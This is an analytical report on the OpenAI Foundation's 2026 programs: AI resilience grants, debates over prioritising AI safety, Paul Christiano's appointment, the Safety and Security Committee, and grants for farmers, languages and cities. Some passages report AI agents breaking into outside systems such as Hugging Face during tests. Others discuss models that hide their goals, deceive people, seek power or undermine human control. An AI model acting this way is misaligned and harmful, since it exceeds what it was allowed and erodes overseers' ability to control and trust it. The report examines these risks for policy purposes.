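The program was still at an early stage when the Foundation advertised for a "founding grantmaker" to find projects, investigate them and recommend grants to the board. This person would also identify organizations that ought to exist and recruit people to start them. The grantmaker would report "for the moment" to Lennart Heim, who directs a different team within AI resilience.

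Heim's team, AI Resources, plans to give grantees access to AI models and computing power as well as money. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources*, the team's main hypothesis is that people can use increasingly capable AI to work on the problems AI creates. A biosecurity group might use it to analyze thousands of suspicious genetic sequences, and a safety group to run experiments on other models.

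The team is exploring deals with several suppliers, including the company. The Foundation has not decided whether providing AI directly is better than giving cash. Cash lets a grantee choose its own tools, or hire a researcher instead. Direct access could be more valuable if computing power became scarce, or if researchers needed models they couldn't buy.

### AI's effects on young people

The Foundation's first aim for young people is to pay for independent research. Zaremba wants to know when AI helps children learn and develop, when it harms them, and how it affects their relationships with other people. The findings would inform decisions by schools and families, as well as design standards for AI products.

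A study that follows children for five years can reveal effects that a short experiment would miss, but the chatbots they used at the start will be out of date by the end. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying features that last from one product to the next, such as remembering a child's secrets or encouraging longer conversations.

This research would also benefit from records of how young people use AI, but the companies that hold them have privacy reasons not to share them. Most charities can only ask for such data, whereas the Foundation controls one of these companies, OpenAI. It could therefore provide data as well as funding, as long as it protected the children's privacy.

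### Published and undisclosed grants

In June, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants and would publish them soon. He named no recipients and did not say how the money would be divided among the four areas. The Foundation has apparently not published a full list of grants or a breakdown by area since. In October, the resilience link on the Foundation's home page still led to the June essay.

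The recipient, amount and purpose of the SecureBio grant are public. If the grant was part of the $130 million, it accounts for about 13 percent, leaving at least $113 million without a published breakdown. Other recipients may have announced their own grants, as SecureBio did. There is no public evidence that the Foundation divided the money equally among the areas, which would give each at least $32.5 million.

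The disclosure gap matters most for model safety, where the Foundation has apparently named no recipients or amounts. By contrast, the nonprofit's 2024 tax return listed every university that received a Superalignment grant. The Foundation also has not said how much of the $130 million it has approved or paid, how long the grants last, or how it chose the recipients.

The company has meanwhile announced its own spending on similar work, which is easy to confuse with the Foundation's program:

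| Project | Donor | Support |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's early warning system | Foundation | $17.2 million |
| The Alignment Project | Company | $7.5 million |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Company | Access to an AI model |
| 14 policy projects | Company | $1 million in total, plus up to $1 million in credits for each |
| Cyberdefense for essential services | Company | $1 billion |

Before Zaremba's program began, OpenAI announced the $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. On May 29, three days before Zaremba's essay, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* introduced the biodefense project, which offers a life sciences model to vetted developers and US government partners.

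The 14 policy projects date from August and follow up on OpenAI's proposals for economic policy, according to the company's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One recipient, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, will study how laboratories and countries can share information about biological risks from AI. Scientific American could not establish how much the group received, according to its article *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*. On average, each project received only about $71,000 in cash, so credits for OpenAI's AI could make up most of the support.

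The cyberdefense pledge is nearly eight times the amount the Foundation was finalizing for all four areas in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes it as a mix of AI tools, training and technical help, starting with providers of essential services in the United States. These providers are among the organizations Zaremba wants to protect. The company's pledge may free the Foundation to concentrate on longer-term work like formal methods, but apparently neither has explained how they will divide the task.

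### Does the history of fire and electricity apply to AI?

The history supports Zaremba's claim that a technology needs safety institutions outside the companies that sell it, but it also shows that they can arrive late. Underwriters Laboratories dates from 1894, and the first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, 15 years after Pearl Street opened. The main federal program to bring electricity to American farms began only in 1935. If Zaremba is right that AI allows only a few years, this is a good reason to fund safety institutions early.

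But people learned to manage fire and electricity through failures that were frequent, visible and usually limited. An electrical fault might burn down a house, but investigators could trace the fire to a bad wire, and the next electrical code could require a better one.

A loss of control over AI might not offer the same chance to learn. Unlike a fire, a capable model with unintended goals could behave well until it had copied itself or gained access to important systems, and by then people might be unable to shut it down. Zaremba himself warns in his essay that models could deceive people.

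In Zaremba's defense, AI is already failing on a smaller scale. SecureBio reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed within about a month that their models had compromised other companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An OpenAI agent broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face during a July test. Engineers can study these incidents much as investigators studied burned houses.

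Small failures are useful only if companies report them and they resemble the large failure people want to prevent. When a model breaks into a website because it pursues its task too aggressively, people may learn little about models that hide their goals. The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety, because each new model may be able to do things that earlier ones could not.

The analogy works better for some parts of the program than others. Cyberattacks happen every day, and most do limited damage, so defenders can learn from experience. Schools and parents can also change how children use AI, although some children may suffer before anyone understands the problem. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control could do enormous harm the first time. Aviation and nuclear power are better models for those risks, because regulators require evidence of safety before a new airliner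 carries passengers or a reactor starts.

Zaremba took the comparison further, telling Heath, "There is no way to align fire. There is no way to align electricity." That is true of fire and electricity themselves, but people did change the devices that use them, putting breakers in electrical systems and guards around stoves. AI developers have even more control over their product, since they choose how to train a model and whether to release it.

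Heath sees the word "resilience" as a sign that Zaremba and OpenAI are comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable and as something people must withstand. But the Foundation can halt the release of an OpenAI model, an option that most funders of resilience lack.

Safety codes also worked because cities and insurers made builders follow them. The Foundation can pay experts to write standards and test AI models, but it can impose the results only on its own company. Other developers could choose whether to accept them, unless governments made them law.

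## The dispute over whether AI safety should come first

In 2024 the nonprofit spent 82 percent of its grant money on AI safety. By December 2026 the Foundation had announced at least $225 million for medical research and more than $130 million for AI resilience, which covers pandemics, cybersecurity and children as well as the safety of AI models. Safety probably gets more money than it used to, because total giving has grown so much, but it is no longer clearly the priority. Several groups of critics object to this order of priorities but disagree about what should come first.

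### Four views of the mission

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued for prioritizing safety in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, written just after the recapitalization. He was glad to see money go to curing diseases but called the cause "highly off mission", because the mission is about AGI. Others who share this view add that drug companies will pay for AI-assisted medicine anyway, since it will be profitable, while nobody else is offering to spend $25 billion on making future AI safer. They think the money should go first to preventing a loss of control over AI.

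The OpenAI Foundation rejects the view that AI safety should come first. On its home page, it describes AI's potential to solve hard problems, says that benefiting humanity also means preparing for the challenges of advanced AI, and calls itself "built to address both". Sam Altman described AI resilience as including technical safety, economic impact, cybersecurity and "much more". Mowshowitz replied that under that description, the Foundation could spend the resilience money on almost anything, from important technical research to ordinary charity.

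Community leaders in California are concerned first with the people AI already affects, and they have argued more about who makes the foundation's decisions than about safety research. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public rather than to its founders or executives. Some critics also want much more independent research on present harms. They called OpenAI's $2 million program on the subject "grantwashing", arguing that small grants can give researchers a conflict of interest while leaving the largest risks unexamined.

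Davidmanheim wants the Foundation to spend tens of billions a year, but little of it on alignment. Davidmanheim argues that making AI safe is the company's purpose, so the Foundation should demand that the company do the work and "should not need to fund it separately". The money could then go to global health and poverty, where Davidmanheim thinks giving well is easier than in a young field like AI safety.

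### What the founding documents require

Two points favor Mowshowitz's reading. If people lose control of AGI, it may benefit nobody, so the rest of the mission depends on safety. And a drug designed with today's AI might help millions of patients without making AGI any more likely to turn out well.

The mission's wording doesn't rank safety above other kinds of work. A perfectly controllable AGI that enriched only its developer's shareholders would fail the mission, which is a reason to spend on jobs and communities. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, lists broadly distributed benefits and long-term safety separately and doesn't rank them. In it, OpenAI does promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead. That promise puts safety ahead of the company's success, but not ahead of other charitable work.

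Under OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. Neither state gave safety a similar priority in the Foundation's grants, so the Foundation can legally choose among many causes. This arrangement fits Davidmanheim's position better than Mowshowitz's.

### How likely and how near a catastrophe is

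When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, he published an estimate that put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These figures imply that the annual risk grows, averaging about 6 percent in each of the second and third years if the world gets through the first.

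Christiano argued that AI may soon automate AI research, and that the resulting systems would then improve the next ones. OpenAI had predicted that this automation could be possible within 18 months. Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years, but that the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. Christiano also argued that because developers reward AI agents for succeeding at tasks, training could teach the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done, and wrote that recent incidents show this is more than a theoretical worry.

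He presented the percentages as his own beliefs, not as the output of a model, and someone who expects slower progress could reasonably give a much lower number. Even readers who accept 15 percent can disagree about grants, because the case for them also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

Christiano wrote that a loss of control could kill most people. If it killed half the world's population, about 4 billion people, a $10 billion safety program that lowered the three-year risk from 15 percent to 14.9 percent would save 4 million lives on average, at $2,500 each. That is half the roughly $5,000 it takes to save a life through the opportunities GiveWell finds in global health. If the program lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, each life would cost $25,000, and malaria prevention would be the better choice. No one can measure differences that small.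 The calculation also leaves out future generations, whose lives would strengthen the case for safety.

Short AGI timelines weaken the case for medical research in particular. Clinical trials take more than seven years on average, so a drug that enters them now would probably arrive after the period Christiano is most worried about. By then, either a safe AGI could be speeding up medicine far more than today's grants can, or a disaster would have made the drug irrelevant. The health program does the most good if AGI takes a long time to arrive. Nobody knows how soon that will be, so funding both health and AI safety makes some sense, but anyone who shares Christiano's forecast would find an even split hard to defend.

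### How much money safety work can absorb

*How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), by the funding platform Manifund, estimates that the world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety and hundreds of billions on AI. Another estimate puts US spending on AI safety at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, probably including work inside AI companies. By comparison, nonprofits spend about $10 billion a year on climate change.

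The Foundation could transform the AI safety field with a small part of its wealth. Half of the $25 billion pledge, spread over ten years, would be $1.25 billion a year. If charities now provide about $500 million a year, this would more than triple charitable funding for the field.

People are scarcer than money in AI safety. Only a few thousand people work on AI risk, and perhaps 30 to 60 of them are grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away about $140 million in 2025 with three investigators, or about $47 million each. At that rate, giving away $5 billion a year would take more than 100 investigators, about twice as many as the whole field has.

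New organizations are also in short supply. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders through *Project Tailwind* to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A major funder wouldn't need to advertise for founders if it were already receiving enough strong proposals. This suggests that the Foundation couldn't spend billions well just by enlarging existing grants, though an organization that could double its staff may still be waiting for a grant.

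*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes a way around the shortage. It calls for $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field within two or three years, with much of the money paying for AI systems to do the research. Funders can spend almost any sum on computing power. But automation would speed up research much sooner where the results are easy to check. If an AI finds an instruction that makes another model misbehave, a tester can try it and confirm the result in minutes. If the AI produces an argument that a new training method is safe, a human expert might need months to evaluate it, and an AI with unintended goals might have built a flaw into the argument.

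### What a Foundation dollar adds

Medical research has many other funders. The US government alone spends a little under $4 billion a year on dementia research, several times what charities spend on all of AI safety. An extra $100 million therefore changes much more in AI safety than in medical research, as long as someone can use it.

This advantage may shrink. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to US philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, has also pledged 5 percent of its shares, worth about $48 billion when Pillai described the pledge in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, to a public benefit fund. Much of this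 money could go to other causes, and most of it hasn't arrived. The Foundation's safety grants would add more now than after other donors have started giving.

All of this money depends on the same industry. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. The Foundation, many AI company employees and probably some of the field's older donors would become poorer at the same time. One commenter replied that safety funding would matter less in that case, because a crash would probably accompany slower AI progress. Even so, researchers who lost their jobs in a crash might not be available when progress sped up again.

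The Foundation also has to consider that the company might respond to its grants by spending less. Suppose the company plans to spend $100 million on testing its models, and the Foundation gives $30 million to outside groups for the same tests. If the company cuts its budget to $70 million, the grants add no testing and save money for a business that outside investors mostly own. This is the best argument for Davidmanheim's position, and it applies most clearly to research that OpenAI needs to release its products.

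It applies much less to work that an outside group can do but the company has little reason to pay for, such as testing competitors' models, publishing embarrassing results, or developing a method that every company can use for free. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan reports. Redwood's findings would have been easier to dismiss if OpenAI had been its main funder. The Foundation's money has a similar problem, because the Foundation controls OpenAI.

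### Proposals for spending billions

In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel held an essay contest that included the question of what to do with the OpenAI Foundation. The contest drew more than 600 entries across all its questions. Several of the published answers start from the premise that researchers are scarce and suggest other things that large sums could buy.

One entrant proposed spending billions on films, advertising, lobbying and election campaigns. The entrant argued that companies can ignore safety research unless a law makes them use it, and that most voters support AI regulation but don't care much about it. The plan was to build a coalition of people already angry about surveillance, polluting data centers or chatbots that harm teenagers, which would unite advocates of AI safety with people who want to address present harms.

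The Foundation cannot legally carry out much of this plan. US law bars charities of its type from funding election campaigns and limits their lobbying. Charities that choose the fixed limits can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying. Lobbying would not absorb billions anyway, since the AI industry spent about $105 million on it at the federal level in 2025. The Foundation could legally fund documentaries and public education, though viewers might doubt a film about AI's dangers if OpenAI's owner had paid for it.

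Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation*, which its author offers as an exploration of ideas rather than a firm recommendation, suggests that the Foundation could work like a venture studio, a fund that develops its own ideas for organizations and then recruits founders to run them. One successful studio, Sutter Hill, invested $3.1 billion in 2021. A few of the new organizations might eventually be able to spend $1 billion or more over their lifetimes on areas such as biosecurity and cyberdefense.

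The Foundation could also use its wealth as a guarantee. Pathways AI proposes a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, to cover catastrophic losses from rogue AI agents or AI-assisted attacks. Hospitals and local governments might then be able to buy coverage that few insurers offer today. Another proposal is a fund to help countries such as India and Nigeria use AI in their tax and customs systems.

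The Foundation's assets are poorly suited to reinsurance. If an OpenAI agent caused a disaster, claims would arrive as the company's shares were falling, so the guarantee would be weakest when people needed it. The Foundation would have to sell shares in advance and keep at least the wealth backing the insurance in safer investments.

*Pulling on AI safety with money* favors "pull" funding, which pays for results. An ordinary grant is "push" funding, which supports people while they try. A funder might promise $500 million for a reliable test of whether a model is hiding its goals and pay nothing until someone produced one. The Foundation wouldn't have to pick the right team, but it would have to define success precisely enough that nobody could win with a test that looked good and didn't work.

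*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* includes paying bounties to AI systems that report misaligned behavior in themselves or other agents. Its author thinks there are much better donation opportunities now and intends the list for when those run out.

### Testing the plan to end airborne disease

Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, won the contest with an essay that Patel published in *Blog prize winners*. Pannu proposes that the Foundation spend $40 billion to $60 billion over ten years to end the spread of disease through indoor air. Pannu looks for projects that both improve everyday life and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Cleaner air would prevent flu as well as engineered pandemics, so donors wouldn't have to choose between health and safety.

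The plan relies on germ-killing far-UVC lamps and has four parts:

| Part | Years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research on safety and effectiveness | 1–3 | $5 billion |
| Guaranteed purchases of lamps | 1–5 | $15 billion |
| Installation in hospitals, schools, airports and workplaces | 2–7 | $15 billion to $25 billion |
| Public campaigns and training for government staff | 1–10 | $3 billion to $5 billion |

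The parts add up to between $38 billion and $50 billion, so the top of Pannu's range leaves about $10 billion unassigned. Even $6 billion a year would be 3.6 percent of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025, less than a private foundation would have to distribute. Pannu estimates the benefits at more than $1 trillion a year, so even 1 percent of them would exceed the annual cost.

The purchase guarantees cover 11.1 million fixtures at about $1,350 each. If a school needed 30, the largest order, for 10 million, would equip about 330,000 schools, so Pannu's goal of protecting every primary school in the OECD looks ambitious but possible. Under the plan, manufacturers would also have enough capacity within five years to equip about 10 percent of the world's buildings. There are well over a billion buildings, so this would take more than 100 million fixtures even at one per building. Pannu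 expects the guarantees to attract $30 billion to $50 billion in private money, but at the same price that would buy only 22 million to 37 million more fixtures.

Installation in hospitals begins in year two, but the research on safety and effectiveness isn't due until the end of year three. Hospitals might reasonably refuse to install thousands of lamps before seeing the results.

The health benefits are easier to achieve than the protection against pandemics. Pannu's research program aims to show that the lamps cut transmission by more than 30 percent. A person with seasonal flu infects about 1.3 others on average, and a 30 percent cut would lower that to about 0.9, enough to make an outbreak shrink. If each person with a new virus infected three others, the same cut would lower that to 2.1. The outbreak would grow more slowly, which could save many lives, but people would still need masks,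 vaccines or other measures to stop it. Lamps in public buildings also don't prevent infections at home.

The research stage looks worth funding on these numbers, and the Foundation can afford $5 billion. The later stages should depend on what the research finds. None of this would satisfy people whose main fear is losing control of AI, because clean air would block one way a hostile AI could kill people but would not make the AI easier to control.

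### The committee that can halt a release

Most donors worried about AI safety can only pay other people to work on it. The Foundation can also give orders to one of the leading AI companies, mainly through its Safety and Security Committee.

The committee began as an advisory body. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, with Altman as one of its four leaders, and gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Altman left that September (Morris, 2024), and the committee gained the power to delay launches.

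The 2025 agreements with the two states made this power harder to take away. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. It may not consider profits, competition or market timing. Its chair can't be a director of the company but may observe all the company's board meetings. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

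Mowshowitz, who condemned the financial terms of the restructuring, called these provisions better than expected and said they would matter more than the Foundation's share of the profits if OpenAI respected their spirit and the committee used its powers wisely. But Mowshowitz doubted this would happen, since most of the people who would have to enforce the rules also run the company's board.

Another gap in the power to halt releases is that a model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face from a training environment. Christiano's fears about automated AI research also concern systems that a company might use only internally. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, so it could probably demand stricter controls on training and internal use, but the agreements explicitly give it the power to halt only releases.

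The committee may also lack the staff to know when to act. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites outsiders who doubt that a handful of part-time directors can do the job, and reports that the company has dissolved four safety teams in about two years. Zico Kolter testified that the committee had twice requested delays, which suggests that it is more than a formality. But its members can object only to risks they know about, and they depend on the company for most of their information.

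### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the board and the committee on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but he can vote only at the Foundation. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model how to respond.

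In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation called Christiano "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and said it wanted directors who would challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano wrote that AI companies in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He added that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior they can verify.

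Some of the harshest criticism came from other safety researchers. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, said such ties had led researchers, including Christiano, to act with low integrity. This critic resigned from Constellation, a research center where Christiano's ideas are influential, and argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field. Others worried that, as a director, Christiano would soften his public warnings. A defender replied that his statement was stark compared with his earlier writing.

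Commenters also asked whether Christiano had signed a non-disparagement agreement restricting him from criticizing OpenAI when he left the company in 2021. He confirmed that he had signed the standard one and had never said so publicly. He added that he held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and holds none now. One commenter who had called his silence a concern found his explanation reasonable. The episode still matters because a safety director's greatest power may be to resign and explain why.

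Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that evaluates advanced AI models. He now recuses himself from all the agency's model evaluations and from any other matter involving OpenAI. This avoids a conflict of interest, but it removes one of the agency's best-known experts from some of its central work.

As one new member, Christiano can't outvote the rest of the committee, or a board that still largely overlaps with the company's. He can ask informed questions, notice weak evidence and make it harder for his colleagues to say that nobody warned them. The committee deliberates in private, so it will be difficult for outsiders to see whether he changes any decisions.

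### Grants or authority

Using its authority over the company can cost the Foundation far more than making grants. If delaying a model for six months lowered the company's value by 5 percent, the Foundation's $167 billion stake would fall by about $8.35 billion, as much as a full year's payout at the private foundation rate. The committee must ignore this loss, but it would still affect the directors who plan the grants, most of whom also oversee the company's finances.

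The Foundation has authority only over OpenAI. If the committee halted a dangerous model, a competitor could release a similar one the next month. Grants can pay for tests, standards and research that affect every company, and Christiano himself thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level will take coordination within and between countries. But because grants can't force a company to halt a model, the Foundation's authority is the stronger tool against the danger from OpenAI's own models, and Davidmanheim is right that the Foundation should demand safety work at OpenAI before paying for it.

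The two tools also support each other. For $50 million a year, or 0.03 percent of its assets, the Foundation could employ 100 people at $500,000 each to inspect the company's models and report directly to the committee. The California agreement already entitles the Foundation to staff and support from the company, but inspectors whose careers depended on the company would be less independent. Even critics who think safety research is too small a field to absorb billions could support this spending.

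## Programs for jobs, civil society, cities and farmers, 2026

Besides its work on medical research and AI resilience, the Foundation announced programs in 2026 for people whose jobs AI may change and for communities that could use AI now. It committed $250 million to the economic work in May but had announced no grants from that money by early November. A civil society program that began 11 weeks later moved much faster.

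### Economic Futures in the Age of AI

Divya Siddarth and Wojciech Zaremba, the head of AI resilience, introduced the economic program on May 27. Siddarth had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which tests ways to give the public a say in AI. The "initial" $250 million is for grants, partnerships and the Foundation's own work in three areas.

The first area is measurement. Siddarth and Zaremba want to know how the value AI creates is divided among workers, companies, customers, governments and owners of capital. Income statistics can miss some of this value. If a free chatbot replaces a $200 visit to an accountant, the client is better off, but recorded incomes show only the accountant's loss. The program would help more countries track employment and wages, and would support updated versions of O*NET, the US database of what each occupation involves.

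The study that the nonprofit "facilitated" before 2023 counted the tasks AI could automate. Siddarth and Zaremba consider this approach useful but incomplete. A job can continue to exist after half its tasks are automated if the employer gives the worker new ones.

The second area is support for workers during the transition. Siddarth and Zaremba write that the evidence on traditional retraining is mixed, so they also want to try wage-loss insurance, job-search help and easier access to unemployment insurance. They would judge these efforts by whether people end up with better work, more stability and more real choices.

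The Foundation can afford to test wage-loss insurance, but a government would have to pay for a national program. If a worker lost a job paying $50,000 a year and took one paying $40,000, insurance that covered half the difference for two years would pay $10,000. The entire $250 million would cover 25,000 such workers, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

The third area covers futures in which much less income comes from wages. Siddarth and Zaremba want to study taxes on capital and windfall profits, some of which OpenAI would presumably pay. Tax rates could adjust automatically, for example by rising when labor's share of national income falls. On the spending side, people might receive cash, shares, public services, guaranteed jobs or access to computing power. The program would turn such proposals into designs that specify who pays, who runs them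 and what evidence would show that they work.

### What became of the jobs program

The first projects were due later in 2026. In early November, none of the OpenAI Foundation's ten latest posts, which went back to June, was about economic grants.

The Foundation had also stopped listing jobs among its priorities. Taylor had included them in the $1 billion plan in March, but when the Foundation restated the plan in August, it mentioned only life sciences, AI resilience and civil society. On October 1, its home page listed the same three as its "initial priority programs".

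The most likely explanation is that the economic work is now part of AI resilience, since Zaremba already included AI's economic effects in that agenda. The Foundation has apparently neither confirmed this nor withdrawn the $250 million.

OpenAI, the company, has named recipients for similar work through 14 policy projects it announced in August. The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that follow people from job to job and "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. The Tax Foundation will study how governments could raise revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits. The 14 projects share $1 million in cash, equal to 0.4 percent of what the Foundation has set aside for its economic program.

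### AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy

Anna Makanju launched the civil society program on August 13. She argues that organizations providing local services have historically been among the last to benefit from new technology, and that access to AI tools won't change this without money and technical help. The program aims to use AI in essential services, help nonprofits adopt it responsibly, and build tools and data that many organizations can share.

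| Work | Partners | Sum | Places | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C care | Common Health Coalition | $100 million | Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts at first | Double cure rates |
| Weather and crop-disease forecasts | Six organizations | $60 million | South Asia, Southeast Asia and East Africa | Reach 100 million farmers in three years |
| Language and voice | 59 other signatories, convened by the Gates Foundation | No sums in the joint announcement | Worldwide | Make AI usable for 3.4 billion more people in five years |
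| City services | Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million from both foundations | Worldwide | Reach up to 100 million residents |

Only the hepatitis C target measures a change in people's lives. The others count how many people receive a service or have access to one.

Two-thirds of Americans with hepatitis C remain untreated, according to Makanju, even though highly effective pills exist. A patient might test positive in an emergency room, miss the next appointment and move house. AI tools could combine that patient's scattered records, flag the missing treatment and help a clinic with few staff decide whom to call first. The coalition wants to use the same system later for HIV prevention and some curable cancers.

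### How a forecast reaches a farmer

The farming partnership has the most detailed plan. Weather forecasts used to require supercomputers that many poorer countries' weather agencies couldn't afford. The OpenAI Foundation says AI models trained on past atmospheric data can now match or beat those forecasts with a fraction of the computing power.

In India, such a forecast has already reached 38 million farmers. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes how researchers chose the AI models that best predicted the monsoon, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and blended them with India's historical rainfall records. The forecast correctly predicted an unusual monsoon.

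The forecast matters because farmers have to guess whether the first heavy rain is the real start of the monsoon. If they plant too early, a dry spell can kill the crop. Suppose false starts come in three years out of ten and each costs a farmer $100 in seed and labor. A forecast that predicts two of the three saves $200 over the decade. If it also causes one needless delay that costs $30, the farmer still gains $170, or $17 a year.

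Under the Foundation's grants, the University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley, will help national weather agencies forecast the start and end of the monsoon, rain at harvest time and extreme heat. CIMMYT, an international center for maize and wheat research, will use AI and satellite data to spot outbreaks of wheat disease earlier. Precision Development, a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone, will turn the forecasts into practical advice. Digital Green, another nonprofit, will add the forecasts to its FarmerChat app and pass farmers' responses back to the forecasters. AIM for Scale, which promotes proven farming innovations, will look for governments and development banks to pay for the service after the grants end.

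Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reported in February that FarmerChat had more than 1 million users in five countries. In September 2026 it had 2.1 million, about 2 percent of the target of 100 million farmers, so most of those farmers will need text messages, voice calls or other channels. It is unclear whether the target includes farmers in India who already receive forecasts.

### What the trials found

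The OpenAI Foundation cites several randomized trials as promising evidence that forecasts change what farmers do. In one, Burlig and colleagues randomly divided 250 Indian villages into three groups. One group received a forecast of when the monsoon would start, another received insurance against a late monsoon, and the third received neither. Farmers who got a worse forecast than they expected planted less land and spent less on some supplies, while those who got a better one spent more. The insurance increased investment but, unlike the forecast, didn't change which crops farmers chose.

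That trial took place before the new AI models were in use, so its results support giving farmers accurate forecasts, whatever method produces them. AI makes those forecasts cheap enough to provide to far more people.

The Innovation Commission, a group that promotes agricultural innovations, estimates the benefits at up to $141 per farmer, partly because farmers share what they learn with their neighbors. The Foundation's grants come to 60 cents for each farmer it hopes to reach. If the average benefit were only 1 percent of the highest estimate, or $1.41, it would still be more than twice that cost. But governments and other funders will also have to pay for part of the service, and farmers may give less attention to a text message than to advice in a carefully supervised trial.

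Some of the leading advocates of the approach also have ties to the grantees. The economist Michael Kremer, who won a Nobel prize for work on reducing poverty, directs a laboratory at the University of Chicago that houses the Innovation Commission's secretariat. The commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) discloses that he also sits on Precision Development's board. These ties are a good reason to have outsiders evaluate the expansion, though they don't undermine the randomized trials.

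The Foundation plans focus groups, impact evaluations and A/B tests. The A/B tests can show which wording works best by sending different versions of a message to random groups of farmers. To learn whether the forecasts raise incomes, evaluators will need to compare farmers who receive them with similar farmers who don't.

### AI in more languages

On September 21, the OpenAI Foundation joined a coalition to make AI work for people whose languages current models handle poorly. Only a small share of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough data to support strong AI, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). Voice AI is especially useful for people who find typing difficult.

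Mistakes in these languages can be dangerous. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken. A model could translate this as "thrown away water", and a health worker relying on the translation might not realize she was in labor.

The coalition plans to build open datasets, tests of how well models perform, and tools that any developer can use. A speech dataset typically pairs recordings with text so that a model can learn to turn one into the other. Google has released one for 27 African languages, and *WAXAL* (Siyavora and Diack, 2026) describes it as open for others to build on. Companies are already paying for some of this work, but they are unlikely to start with languages that have few paying customers.

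Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the commitment, but OpenAI's only signatory was the Foundation. The plan depends on companies putting the data into their models. The Foundation could press the company it controls to do so, but the company hasn't promised anything under the agreement.

A secretariat will track what each member contributes, although the coalition was still working out its governance when it launched. Whether the coalition meets its target will be hard to judge without a definition of "able to use". A voice assistant that gets one word in five wrong might be good enough for a question about the weather but not for one about medicine. The members also acknowledge in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* that many people will need electricity, internet connections and cheap devices before better models can help them.

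### City services

On October 14 the OpenAI Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation opened applications for Cities Deliver. The money goes to nonprofits that work with city governments, rather than to the governments themselves. Grants range from $500,000 to $2 million, so $50 million could pay for 25 to 100 projects in public health, economic mobility, environmental resilience and civic engagement.

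The program grew out of a 2023 meeting that the Rockefeller Foundation organized with OpenAI for more than 40 civic leaders. The Rockefeller Foundation later supported flood alerts in Rio de Janeiro, forecasts of dengue outbreaks in Cali, Colombia, and a platform that connects Cape Town's government with residents. It now plans further grants to expand all three.

The goal of reaching up to 100 million people comes to about 50 cents per person. A flood warning system could be said to reach all of Rio's roughly 6 million residents on the day it starts, so about 16 projects in cities of that size would meet the target even if the warnings had not yet helped anyone avoid a flood. Counting the people who left a danger zone in time would be harder but much more informative.

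### Is AI the right remedy?

The case that these programs help people the market neglects is strongest for farmers. Forecasts could help many of them, but a company that sells forecasts can't earn much from people with very low incomes, and its customers can pass the information to neighbors for free. The same problem discourages businesses from spending on speech data for small languages, which could also help many people.

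AIM for Scale's weather program already had support from a $200 million fund created by the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation, according to Aletihad, and that support helped coordinate a wider $1 billion effort. The OpenAI Foundation is mainly extending this work to more countries and to crop diseases.

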